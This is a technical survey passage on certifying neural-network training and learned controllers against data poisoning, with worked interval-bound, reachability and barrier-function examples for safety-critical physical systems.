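The fleet defence of Zhang and colleagues withstood eight attacks in simulation, but an untested attack might still defeat it. A certificate covers every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has thought of. For models trained by gradient descent, several research groups compute certificates from the reachable set of parameters, which contains all the parameter values that training could produce under the permitted attacks.

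Trying every attack is rarely possible. If an adversary may flip any five labels in a dataset of 100, there are about 75 million ways to choose them. If the adversary may shift a label by any amount up to a limit, the number of possible datasets is infinite. Most methods therefore enclose the reachable set, which contains every model an attack could produce, in a larger set with a simpler shape. If every model in the larger set behaves acceptably, so does every reachable model. If some model in the larger set does not, the method does not establish whether an attack could produce that model.

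### The attack limits

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduces Abstract Gradient Training. This method keeps an interval for every parameter and updates the interval whenever the learner updates the parameter.

The engineer first sets three limits: the number of examples $n$ that the adversary can alter, the largest change to each input feature, and the largest change to each label. The adversary may know everything about training, including the order of the data and the starting parameters, but can change only the data. The certificate therefore applies to one training run, and the engineer must redo the calculation after retraining with a different random starting point or data order.

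The method allows for up to $n$ altered examples in every batch, so with 200 batches and $n = 100$, it protects against up to 20,000 alterations. An engineer who expects only 100 alterations in the whole dataset still has to set $n$ to 100, because all of them could fall in the same batch.

### How one update changes the intervals

Training starts from known parameters, so every interval initially has zero width. For each batch, the method then bounds the network's outputs, the gradients and the new parameters.

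The method bounds the network's outputs with interval arithmetic. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input between 1.9 and 2.1, their product lies between 1.71 and 2.31. Many networks then replace negative values with zero, so the method does the same to both ends of the interval. Repeating this layer by layer gives an interval for the output. Sosnin and colleagues compute a second set of bounds by drawing straight lines above and below each unit's response. These bounds tend to be tighter for deep networks, but plain intervals can be tighter for shallow ones, so the method keeps whichever is tighter.

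The method next works backwards through the network to bound each example's gradient. It does this once for the clean example, with only the parameters uncertain, and again with the features and label also allowed to vary within the attack limits. The difference between the two results bounds what the adversary could gain by altering that example.

To bound the average gradient of a batch of $b$ examples, the method assumes that the adversary alters the worst $n$. If $\delta_i$ is the upper bound on the clean gradient of example $i$ and $\tilde\delta_i$ the upper bound after poisoning, the upper bound on the average is

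$$\Delta_U = \frac{1}{b}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{b}\delta_i + \text{the sum of the } n \text{ largest values of } (\tilde\delta_i-\delta_i)\right].$$

The lower bound $\Delta_L$ works the same way in the other direction. The method selects the worst examples separately for each parameter, which makes the bounds looser. Suppose $n = 1$, and altering one image changes the first parameter most, while altering a different image changes the second most. A real adversary could alter only one of them, but the method allows for both changes at once.

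With learning rate $a$, the parameter interval $[\theta_L, \theta_U]$ then becomes

$$[\theta_L - a\Delta_U,\ \theta_U - a\Delta_L].$$

Sosnin and colleagues prove by induction that this interval always contains every reachable value. At the start, the interval contains only the known starting value, which is the only reachable one. If the interval contains every reachable value before an update, then every possible old value lies between $\theta_L$ and $\theta_U$, and every possible gradient lies between $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$. Subtracting $a$ times the gradient therefore gives a value inside the new interval.

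After training, the engineer can run a test input through the network with the final parameter intervals. If the lowest possible score for one class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted attack can change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this check guarantees the correct prediction.

### Two updates by hand

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and learns from four examples, each with an input of 1 and a label of 1. The loss is half the squared error, so an example with label $y$ has the gradient $\theta - y$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5. Every batch contains all four examples, and the adversary can move one label per batch by up to 0.4.

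At the start, each clean gradient is −1, and the poisoned one lies between −1.4 and −0.6. The average of the four gradients lies between −1.1 and −0.9, so the first update moves $\theta$ into the interval [0.45, 0.55]. This interval is exact, because changing one label to 0.6 gives 0.45 and changing it to 1.4 gives 0.55.

For the second update, the clean gradients lie between −0.55 and −0.45. The poisoned label can shift the average by up to 0.1 either way, so the average lies between −0.65 and −0.35. The new lower end is $0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.35 = 0.625$, and the new upper end is $0.55 + 0.5 \times 0.65 = 0.875$.

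No attack can reach these endpoints. The upper endpoint combines an old value of 0.55 with a gradient of −0.65, but the gradient can be −0.65 only if the old value is 0.45. The method treats the $\theta$ it is updating and the $\theta$ in the gradient as if they could have different values. If we write the update as $0.5\theta + 0.5\bar{y}$, where $\bar{y}$ is the average label, $\theta$ appears only once. The average label lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the true range is [0.675, 0.825].

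The extra width grows with every update:

| Update | True range of $\theta$ | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.675 to 0.825 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.788 to 0.963 | 0.638 to 1.113 |
| 4 | 0.844 to 1.031 | 0.531 to 1.344 |
| 10 | 0.899 to 1.099 | −4.67 to 6.67 |

Clean learning is a contraction here, so each update halves the existing uncertainty before the adversary adds more. Interval arithmetic instead multiplies that uncertainty by 1.5.

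*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) analyses this problem for a similar method. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so a parameter's interval cannot shrink. The paper also shows that, even for a loss with a single minimum, the bounds can start to diverge once the interval includes the optimum. In the worked example, the optimum lies between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on the attack. The computed interval reaches this range at the third update, and its lower end starts moving away at the fourth.

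Lorenz and colleagues conclude that fewer updates give tighter bounds. In the worked example, training at a learning rate of 1 takes only one update, and the computed interval of [0.9, 1.1] is exact. They also recommend a small learning rate, but this may not help if training then takes more updates. At a rate of 0.1, the model takes 13 updates to get about as close to 1 as it does in two updates at 0.5, and the computed interval is almost twice as wide as at 0.5.

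### Why unlimited changes require clipping

If the adversary can replace an example with anything, that example's gradient has no limit, and neither does the parameter interval. The learner therefore has to clip gradients to certify training against such an adversary. Sosnin and colleagues clip each component of each example's gradient to between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. To raise the average gradient as much as possible, the adversary would remove the $n$ examples with the lowest gradients and add $n$ examples with gradients of $\kappa$. The upper bound on the average gradient is therefore the sum of the $b-n$ largest values of $\delta_i$ plus $n\kappa$, all divided by $b$.

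With $\kappa = 1$ and one replaced example, the first update in the worked example gives an interval of [0.25, 0.5], however extreme the false label is. This certificate is valid only if the learner clips its gradients in this way. If the adversary can make only bounded changes, the learner can train as usual.

### Power use, retinal images and steering

In their first experiment, Sosnin and colleagues trained networks to predict household power consumption from a dataset of about two million records, using one pass through the data in batches of 10,000. The bounds on the prediction error remained informative even when the adversary could make limited changes to every record. The bounds were looser for wider or deeper networks and tighter for larger batches. With a higher learning rate, the networks learned faster, but the bounds also loosened faster.

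Sosnin and colleagues also attacked this model, altering 2,000 records in each batch to push chosen parameters as far as possible. The parameters stayed close to their clean values, while the computed intervals were much wider. Because the attacks were simple, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from loose bounds and how much from weak attacks.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a network to separate healthy from diseased eyes in retinal scans, leaving out the rarest disease. They then added that disease and retrained only the network's final layers. They assumed that an adversary might have altered the new images or their labels. Each batch had 6,000 images, half of them new.

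With about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the new images, the certified accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before it learned from those images. With more wrong labels, the certificate could no longer guarantee that retraining had helped. (An appendix gives the share of new images as 30%, which would make 600 wrong labels a third of them.) The network was much less robust to backdoor attacks. Even without poisoning, a change of 0.009 to each pixel at test time brought the certified accuracy below 50%.

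The third experiment is the closest to a cyber-physical system because its network predicted a car's steering angle from camera images. Sosnin and colleagues trained the network on five driving videos, then retrained its final layers on a sixth with difficult lighting. In their illustrated example, an attacker could change up to 300 labels in each batch of 10,000, each by up to 0.01. For each image, the method gave a range of steering angles that contained the prediction of every model the attack could produce.

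Retraining reduced the error on the new video. But the guaranteed limit on the error rose with the number of suspect labels, and it rose much faster when each label could be further from the truth. The certificate assumes that the first five videos were clean. It also covers only recorded images, and if the car steers differently, its camera will capture different ones. To show that the car stays in its lane, an engineer would have to combine the parameter bounds with a model of the vehicle.

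Sosnin and colleagues timed the calculation on four datasets. For three of them, it took about 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as ordinary training. For the retinal model, it took almost ten times as long, at 0.96 seconds per update instead of 0.10.

The method's limits affected the design of these experiments. Interval bounds tend to loosen exponentially as networks get deeper, and they are especially loose for classifiers with many classes. Useful guarantees therefore often require short training runs and large batches. In the worked example, using a batch of 400 with one suspect label would cut the interval's half-width after ten updates from 5.7 to 0.057. A larger batch helps only if the poisoned share falls.

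### Ensembles over data shards

Another way to limit an attack is to divide the training data into separate shards, train a model on each and combine their predictions by vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its shard, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 3,000 models classify an image, with 1,900 voting for one class and 1,100 for another. Each flipped label can move at most one vote from the leading class to the other, which reduces the lead of 800 by two, so the adversary would have to flip at least 400 labels to remove it. This holds regardless of how the models train, even for deep networks and long training.

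Sosnin and colleagues compared Abstract Gradient Training with a published ensemble of this kind, Deep Partition Aggregation, on classifying handwritten digits after an adversary had flipped some of the training labels. The ensemble had a higher certified accuracy in every case. The ten classes made this a hard test for interval bounds. To keep the bounds useful, the researchers compressed each image to 32 numbers and put all 60,000 training images in every batch, so the model trained for only three updates.

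The ensemble gets its advantage from 3,000 models, which take 3,000 times as much storage as one. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the ensemble took about 20 hours to train, whereas the paper's own method computed its bounds in a few seconds. The ensemble's individual models were also larger than the single model in the comparison, so the difference in accuracy does not come only from the shards.

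Dividing 60,000 images among 3,000 models leaves 20 images for each. This may be enough for handwritten digits, but a model for a more complex task might learn little from so few examples. Running the ensemble also takes a lot of computation. A braking system that makes 20 decisions a second would need 60,000 model evaluations a second. Using fewer shards would reduce the computation, but an adversary could then change the result with fewer poisoned examples.

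An ensemble replaces the original model with a more robust system, while Abstract Gradient Training measures how robust an existing model and its training procedure are.

### Tightening the bounds

A solver can remove much of the slack by treating each update as a single calculation. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) writes the network's output, the gradient and the update as equations, then uses a solver to find the smallest and largest possible value of each new parameter. Because $\theta$ is a single variable in these equations, the solver would find the true range of [0.675, 0.825] in the worked example.

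This approach also removes overestimation that arises inside the network. In an example from the paper, two inputs can each lie between 0 and 2. One unit adds them, another subtracts the second from the first, and both replace negative results with zero. The network's output is the second unit's value minus the first's. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 2, but the output can never be positive, because the difference between two non-negative numbers cannot exceed their sum. The solver finds the exact range, −4 to 0.

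Lorenz and colleagues tested their method on a simple dataset with two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons. When the adversary could change every feature by up to 0.01, their method certified 81.4% of test points, compared with 69.0% for Abstract Gradient Training. With a limit of 0.0001, both methods certified about 83% to 84%.

The solver also allows more specific attack limits. For a health survey, for example, Lorenz and colleagues assumed that people might have overstated their mental health by one level but never understated it. Under this assumption, they could guarantee that 91.5% of the model's predictions would stay the same. An engineer could use the same kind of limit for a sensor that can read too high but not too low.

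However, the solver must find a minimum and a maximum for every parameter at every update, and the difficulty can rise steeply. In the first two updates, it explored four branches for a batch of 10 and a limit of 0.01, compared with 174,552 for a batch of 100 and a limit of 0.1.

The method still puts the parameters into separate intervals after each update, which discards any links between them. Sosnin and colleagues measured the effect of this in their 2025 paper by giving a solver several updates at once. Their test model had ten parameters and learned from 128 half-moon points in 14 updates, and the adversary could flip one label. The total width of the ten final intervals was:

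| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Solver, one update at a time | 198.5 | about 5 minutes |
| Solver, five updates at a time | 52.2 | about 15 hours |
| Solver, all 14 updates together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving each update precisely removed less than half of the width, so most of the slack in this test came from treating the updates separately. Sosnin and colleagues also trained a model for each possible label flip and found that real attacks reached both ends of every interval in the last row. Because the test allowed only one flip, training all 128 models would have been an easier way to find the answer. A solver is more useful when the adversary can make several changes or shift values continuously.

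*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to search directly for the most harmful poisoned dataset, such as the one that causes the most errors on a test set, without using parameter intervals. Every dataset the solver finds within the attacker's limits is a real attack, so the worst one found so far gives a lower bound on the possible harm. The solver also computes an upper bound, which certifies that no attack within those limits can do more harm. When the two bounds meet, the worst attack is known exactly.

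They demonstrated this only for linear models with at most 320 training examples. On a half-moon dataset with 100 examples, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only when the adversary flipped at most five labels. With more flips, its certificate was still valid but not exact. Earlier methods, including Abstract Gradient Training, could not certify any test points on these datasets.

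The same solver found the most harmful way to alter 50 of the 320 training labels for a model that predicts diabetes progression. The false labels made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. An engineer would probably notice the oscillation during training, but not a constant corruption.

### Certificates for reinforcement learning

For a learner that stores its Q-values in a table, the reward-poisoning limit of $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ already bounds all the values it can eventually reach. Finding such bounds for learners that use neural networks requires other methods.

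*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides certificates for programs that learn a policy entirely from recorded data. It covers adversaries who corrupt whole runs during data collection and adversaries who alter individual steps afterwards. One guarantee concerns whether the policy's action in a given state stays the same despite the poisoning, and the other concerns the policy's expected total reward. For a physical machine, a guarantee about the action in a dangerous state may matter more, because a policy with a high expected reward can still crash on rare occasions.

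## How much error can the physical system tolerate, and how is that checked?

The check compares the largest parameter error an attack can cause in the model with the largest parameter error at which the physical system provably stays within its safety limits. The system passes if the first is no larger than the second. Both bounds are needed because a limit on how far an attack can move the model's parameters does not by itself show that the physical system is safe.

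### A worked check

Take the unstable plant with a coefficient of 1.2 again, this time with a disturbance $w$:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad u_k = -Kx_k.$$

The disturbance is at most 0.1 in either direction, and the plant is safe while $x$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A learning component sets the gain $K$, whose correct value is 0.9.

With the correct gain, each step multiplies a deviation by 0.3 and adds at most 0.1. If an attack lowers the gain by $e$, the factor rises to $0.3+e$. A plant that starts within its deviation limit of 0.5 then deviates by at most $0.5(0.3+e)+0.1$ after one step, which is within the limit as long as $e$ is at most 0.5. The same argument applies to every later step, so under that condition the plant never exceeds its limit.

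With a larger error, a constant push of 0.1 can break the limit even if the plant starts at zero, because the deviation approaches $0.1/(0.7-e)$:

| Fall in the gain | Loop factor | Deviation under a constant push | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | approaches 0.14 | safe |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | approaches 0.25 | safe |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | approaches 0.5 | just safe |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | approaches 1 | stable but unsafe |
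| 0.7 | 1.0 | grows without limit | not stable |

The parameter error of the learner described earlier could approach 0.6 under sustained corruption. If the gain comes from that learner, the loop would stay stable, since stability only requires an error below 0.7. But with an error of 0.6, a constant push takes the state from zero to 0.52 in seven steps, which fails the safety check. The difference between the error that stability allows and the error that safety allows can be much greater in larger systems, where a stable loop can overshoot.

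The engineer can close the gap by limiting the corruption of the gradients or by changing the intended gain. Limiting the corruption of each gradient to 0.5 would keep the parameter error within 0.5. The plant is safe with any gain between 0.4 and 2.0, but the intended gain of 0.9 is only 0.5 above the lower limit. Aiming for 1.2, the middle of the range, would raise the tolerance to 0.8 in both directions, but it would also make commands a third larger.

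### Reachable sets

For larger systems, engineers can compute the reachable set of physical states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes a forward reachable set, which contains every state the plant can reach from a given starting set, from a backward one, which contains every state that can lead to a given target. If the target is the set of unsafe states, the backward set contains every state from which the plant can break its limit. With a gain error of 0.6, the worked plant can break the limit in one step from a deviation above 0.44, in two steps from one above 0.38, and in seven steps from any state.

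*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to compute forward sets for a plant with a neural controller. The verifier bounds the next state above and below by linear functions of the current state. Plain interval arithmetic would treat the two appearances of $x$ in $1.2x - 0.9x$ as unrelated, so a plant with the correct gain could seem to jump from 0.5 to 1.15 in one step. The linear bounds keep $x$ as a single variable and give the true limit of 0.25. If the bounds are too loose to give an answer, the verifier splits the set of states into smaller boxes and computes new bounds for each. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the verifier may still run out of time and return no answer.

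Calculating which states a system can reach over 100 steps can prove it safe for only those 100 steps. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) state two conditions for extending the proof to unlimited time. The states reachable at one step must include all those reachable at the next, and no state reached up to then may be unsafe, including those the plant passes through between control steps.

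Whether the proof succeeds depends on the starting set. With a gain error of 0.5 and a start between −0.2 and 0.2, the sets for the plant in the worked example grow to ±0.26, then ±0.308, and keep growing towards ±0.5 without reaching it, so the condition never holds. If the engineer starts with ±0.5 instead, the next set is also ±0.5 and the proof is complete after one step.

As with the parameter bounds, a controller that fails certification may still be safe, because the computed sets usually contain states that the real plant cannot reach.

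Engineers can enlarge a reachable set to allow for a faulty controller. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) does this for a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The method calculates the reachable set as boxes, using a faster neural approximation of the controller, then enlarges each box to cover the approximation error.

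The same method could cover poisoning if the attack bound limits how far the controller's commands can change. In the worked plant, a gain error of 0.5 changes the command by at most 0.25 while the state is within its limits. Adding 0.25 to the disturbance gives a largest next deviation of $0.15 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.5$, the same threshold as before.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h(x)$ is a safety margin that is zero or more in the safe states and negative elsewhere. In continuous time, the condition that Li and colleagues verify is

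$$\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x)) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

for some positive $\alpha$. The left-hand side is the rate at which the margin changes. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero.

For a system that runs in steps, the matching condition is that at least a fixed share of the margin remains after each step. In the worked plant, the margin is $h = 0.5-|x|$. With a gain error of 0.5, at least 80% of the margin remains after each step, whatever the disturbance. With a gain error of 0.6, a state at the limit can move past it to a margin of −0.05, so the proof fails.

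One check over the safe states covers all future time, without tracking the plant step by step. The hard part is finding a suitable function $h$, because the check can fail with a poor choice even when another would have worked.

The basic condition treats the plant model as exact. Li and colleagues give a related result for plants with disturbances, which uses an energy-like function $V$ that is zero at rest and positive elsewhere. Suppose each step satisfies

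$$V(x_{k+1}) \le (1-\kappa)V(x_k) + \psi(w_k),$$

where $\psi(w_k)$ never exceeds $\nu$. A plant that starts with $V$ at or below a level $\rho$ then stays there if $\nu/\kappa \le \rho$. (They also require that no step leaves the region covered by the check.) With $V=|x|$, $\kappa = 0.7-e$ and $\nu = 0.1$, this is the condition $0.1/(0.7-e)\le 0.5$ from the worked check. The engineer can also treat the gain as an uncertain input and ask the verifier to cover its whole attacked range.

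Some papers use a control barrier function, which gives a weaker guarantee. It shows that in every safe state, at least one permitted command would keep the plant safe, but not that a learned controller picks such a command.

### Contraction metrics and permitted model error

A contraction metric measures distance so that any two motions of a plant within a region get closer together. The way it measures distance can vary with the plant's state. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) calculates how wrong the plant model can be before the proof of contraction fails.

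Write the real plant as $f(x)+d(x)$, where $f$ is the model and $d$ its error. Let $\delta_0$ limit the size of the error and $\delta_1$ limit its slope, meaning how fast it changes from one state to another. If the model satisfies the contraction condition with slack $\eta$, the real plant is also contracting when

$$\mu_1\delta_0 + 2b\,\delta_1 < \eta,$$

where $b$ is an upper limit on the metric and $\mu_1$ measures how fast the metric varies between states.

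In an example with two state variables, the slack was 0.0386, $b$ was 5.94 and $\mu_1$ was 1.87. For the form of error that Preciado tried, the formula allows a size of about 0.003, in a system whose state moves at speeds of up to about 6. The error's slope accounts for about 85% of the slack used. The condition still held at every sampled point when the error was four times as large, so the limit was cautious, although sampling cannot prove that the condition held between those points.

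In the worked plant, the slope of the model error matters because it changes the loop factor. An error of $0.3x$ raises the factor from 0.3 to 0.6, while a constant error of 0.3 leaves it unchanged. The constant error still shifts the resting point, and together with the disturbance it can push the state to 0.57, past the safety limit. A contraction proof therefore needs a separate check that the motions stay in the safe region. In Preciado's example, a motion that starts at one corner of the verified region leaves it at once.

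One of Preciado's verifiers checks the condition at each point on a grid, requiring enough slack to cover the space around that point. He estimates that a grid like the one in the example would need about 250,000 points for two state variables, 240 billion for four and $4\times10^{17}$ for six. An adaptive method that splits only the difficult regions can take less computation, but the amount can still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

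The engineer must supply $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$, and Preciado notes that a finite set of data cannot establish either by itself. The engineer might derive them from physical knowledge, such as the largest force a tyre can exert. If they come only from a fitted model's errors on recorded data, an adversary who poisons that data can also make the errors look small.

### Contracts for perception

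A perception contract specifies which outputs of a perception network are acceptable for each true state, such as a car being 20 metres ahead. This makes it possible to state what the network should do without listing every image that shows that state, which nobody can do. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* gives two conditions. Conformance requires the network's output to always be acceptable in the environments that the contract covers. Correctness requires every acceptable output to lead the controller to keep the physical system in a chosen set of safe states.

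If the example plant's controller has the right gain but receives an estimated state, an error of $c$ in the estimate changes the command by $0.9c$. At the safety limit, the plant can tolerate a command change of 0.25, so the contract can allow an estimation error of about 0.28. At zero, it can allow an estimation error of 0.44.

The paper tested these ideas on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but learned perception led to a collision or a lane departure in 45. An added program then worked out which true states could have produced each perception output and acted on the riskiest. It made 33 of the 45 scenarios safe and lengthened those journeys by an average of 2.8%.

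In the other 12, the true state fell outside the set the program had inferred, so conformance failed. The researchers had learned these sets from three hours of simulated driving, and about one in eleven test observations did not conform.

Bad weather caused these errors, not an adversary. An attacker who poisoned the network could try to cause violations on a few chosen images, which a random test would probably miss. The correctness half of the contract would still hold, because it does not depend on the network's parameters.

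### Joining a network's proof to the plant's

A theorem prover is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026), the safety proof has two halves:

$$\psi(N) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{for every } f,\ \psi(f) \Rightarrow \Phi(W(S(f))).$$

A specialised solver shows that the network $N$ has a property $\psi$. The theorem prover shows that any controller $f$ with this property makes the whole system safe, meaning that the controller, the ordinary software $S$ and the physical world $W$ together meet the safety requirement $\Phi$.

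For the worked plant, $\psi$ could be the condition that $|1.2x + u(x)| \le 0.4$ for every state $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5. The disturbance changes the state by at most 0.1, so the next state also stays in that range. Every gain from 0.4 to 2.0 satisfies $\psi$, and a neural network of any size might too.

Daggitt and colleagues apply the method to a car in a crosswind. A network adjusts the car's sideways velocity, using the current and previous readings of its position. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the road's centre, the network's output must be within 1.25 of the previous reading minus twice the current one. Proofs in four theorem provers confirm that a car whose network meets this requirement never leaves the road, as long as the wind changes by at most 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25.

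This guarantee has no time limit, whereas automated reachability tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps, according to Daggitt and colleagues. For the braking car, 300 steps would cover 15 seconds.

The second case is a device that doses an antibiotic, using a network with five inputs such as the patient's weight and current drug concentration. The network must choose a dose small enough that its peak concentration, added to the current concentration, stays within the safe limit. If the limit is 30 and the concentration is 20, the new dose may add at most 10 at its peak. The proof shows that if the network always meets this condition, the total never exceeds the limit, however many doses follow. It uses a simple model that treats the body as a single volume of blood, and it assumes that each dose has passed its peak before the next is given.

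If someone later updates the network, the plant's half of the proof remains valid, but the solver must run again to check whether the new network has the property. Daggitt and colleagues' software stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the network file that the solver checked. In two of the four theorem provers, it uses the hash to detect changes to the file. The theorem provers accept the solver's answer without checking it, so a fault in the solver could invalidate the whole proof.

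Checking the finished network is especially useful against poisoning because the result does not depend on how the network got its parameters. A controller that passes has the required property and is safe in the modelled plant, even if it was poisoned. The engineer needs a bound on the attack only when approving a training process in advance, or when a component keeps learning and there is no time to check each version.

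### Searching for failures

Simulation can also test a system, and it can include the real software, camera images and vehicle details that a proof would leave out. A single failure in an accurate simulation shows that the system is unsafe, but a search that finds no failure does not prove that the system is safe.

Whether a search finds a failure depends heavily on how it chooses its tests. If a simulator draws each disturbance at random between −0.1 and 0.1, the state of the worked plant with a gain error of 0.6 exceeds its limit in only about one step in 20,000, so a run of 1,000 steps would usually miss the failure. A search for the worst sequence would soon try a constant push and find the failure at step seven.

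Li and colleagues begin with a directed search of this kind. It starts from many candidate states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that brings it closest to violating the condition. They begin the slower proof only if the search finds no violation. When a check fails at some points, Preciado's method adds those points to the training data and retrains the metric.

If 3,000 independent random tests produce no failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than one test in 1,000 would fail. But this holds only for conditions drawn in the same way as those in the tests. The tests may never trigger a backdoor that responds to one particular road sign.

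### Choosing the threshold

A threshold can cover the worst case or allow a small probability of failure. For the plant with a gain error of 0.6, one breach per 20,000 steps is about one every 17 minutes at 20 steps a second. An adversary who could also control the disturbance could cause a breach in a third of a second.

Someone who poisons training data usually cannot control disturbances such as wind, so it can be reasonable to assume the worst parameter error but treat the disturbance as random. The engineer then has to know the disturbance's distribution. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) offers a compromise by measuring the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases under the least favourable distribution allowed. Its closed-loop demonstration uses a linear plant and a six-neuron controller.

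Errors in the plant model reduce the learning error that the system can tolerate. In the worked example, if the plant's coefficient could be 1.3 instead of 1.2, the system can tolerate a fall in the gain of 0.4, down from 0.5. If the disturbance could also reach 0.15, it can tolerate a fall of 0.3.

A safe system can fail the check if the bounds are too loose. With a tolerance of 0.5, the one-parameter learner from the earlier interval example would pass the check for four updates and fail from the fifth onwards, although no permitted attack could move its parameter by more than 0.1.

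A wrong plant model is worse, because it can make an unsafe system pass the check. In the earlier example, the attack of Digge and colleagues led an engineer to choose a gain of −1.1. Calculated with the false plant model, the tolerance is still 0.5, but the real loop is unstable even with no learning error.

Shinohara and colleagues prove that if an adversary may have arbitrarily altered the records of an output, no design rule that uses only the data can guarantee a hard limit on that output, because some plant that fits the data would violate that limit. They recommend protected storage for the records of every output that has a safety limit.

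Each parameter update also requires a new check. Kresse and colleagues reduce this work for controllers that divide the state space into cells and assign one fixed action to each. Their method can repair a few cells and then resume the reachability calculation from the earliest step the change could affect. A training update to an ordinary neural network usually changes its output almost everywhere, so the calculation has to restart from the beginning.

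Engineers can also approve a whole range of parameters in advance. In the worked example, the plant's state stays within 0.5 even if the gain changes at every step, provided the gain remains between 0.4 and 2.0. This works because the same set of states is safe for every gain in that range. A larger system needs one barrier function that covers all the permitted parameters. Separate proofs for each setting are not enough, because switching between two loops that are each safe can make a plant unstable.

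### Has anyone joined the two bounds?

Searches of papers published since 2025 found none that uses a bound on poisoning to prove that a physical plant stays within its safety limits. The closest was *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which links the number of poisoned records to the total reward a policy earns when it runs.

One training method adds random noise to each update so that a small group of records cannot change the resulting policy much. In the video game Freeway, the method guaranteed that the expected score would fall by less than half even if an adversary had poisoned about 7% of the recorded games. An earlier method could guarantee this for only 0.008%. Even without an attack, the noise lowered the average score for one of the learning algorithms from about 20 to between 16 and 17.

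In principle, an engineer could adapt this guarantee to safety by scoring a run as 1 if the machine stays within its limits and 0 if it does not. The expected score would then be the probability of a safe run, so a guarantee that preserves half the score would allow half the runs to fail. Apart from a small correction, the guaranteed score is the clean score multiplied by $e^{-\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ rises with the number of poisoned records and falls as the noise increases. Preserving half the score requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.7, but guaranteeing that 99.9% of runs are safe would require about 0.001, and therefore far more noise or far fewer poisoned records.

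A more direct method would start from the parameter intervals of Sosnin and colleagues. An engineer could use them to bound the controller's command in every safe state, add the possible change in the command to the disturbance, and run a reachability or barrier check. Methods for computing the bounds and running the check already exist for small networks.

Apart from loose bounds, the main difficulty is that the attack bound assumes fixed training data. If a machine learns from its own operation, a parameter error also changes the data, and the error can grow, as in the earlier retraining example. The engineer would therefore have to calculate both bounds together for the closed loop.

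## Can corruption be caught or contained during operation?

When a component keeps learning, engineers may not have time to prove each new version safe. They can instead check its data for signs of corruption, or limit what a corrupted component can make the machine do. Both approaches rely on some part of the system that the adversary cannot reach.

### What a data set alone cannot reveal

Shinohara and colleagues prove that a record alone cannot always reveal poisoning. Their proof uses two plants that differ only in what one sensor measures. For example, suppose a tank's level is 2 and the flow out of it is 5. In the first plant, a meter reports the flow, so the clean record reads 5. In the second, the meter reports the flow plus the level, which is 7, but the adversary subtracts the level from the stored record, so it also reads 5. The two records match at every other step as well, so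 a detector that accepts the first plant's clean record must also accept the second plant's poisoned one.

Installing more sensors doesn't help detect the corruption, and neither does knowing that the adversary altered only one measurement. Extra sensors can expose a false reading if the engineer already knows how each sensor relates to the plant's state, but here the engineer has to learn that relation from the same record that may contain the false reading. Detection becomes possible under further assumptions, such as that the adversary left a long enough stretch of data unaltered.

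Shinohara and colleagues show that, because of the same ambiguity, data cannot guarantee that an output stays within a safety limit if its records are unprotected. In the tank example, the meter might measure the flow plus 100 times the level. The protected records would be the same, but the meter's true reading would be 205, so the engineer cannot rule out that the plant exceeds a limit of 10. They also show that unprotected records cannot improve a controller's worst-case performance, so an engineer who wants a worst-case guarantee loses nothing by ignoring them.

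A reassuring anomaly score can be equally misleading. In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found that data poisoning can make the designed control loop unstable without changing the score.

### Repairing the record with new measurements

Once the plant is running, new measurements can supply the missing evidence. Secure DeePC, a controller proposed by Shinohara and colleagues, uses them to repair the old record. It builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which chooses commands without fitting a separate model. At each step, DeePC combines stretches of recorded data into weighted sums that begin like the plant's recent behaviour. The rest of each sum predicts what the plant would do next under particular commands. The controller picks the prediction that best meets the control objective within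 every limit, applies its first commands and repeats the calculation.

Secure DeePC begins with only the protected records, so it can enforce limits only on the commands and the protected outputs. It also adds a small random signal to each command, which soon makes the new data persistently exciting.

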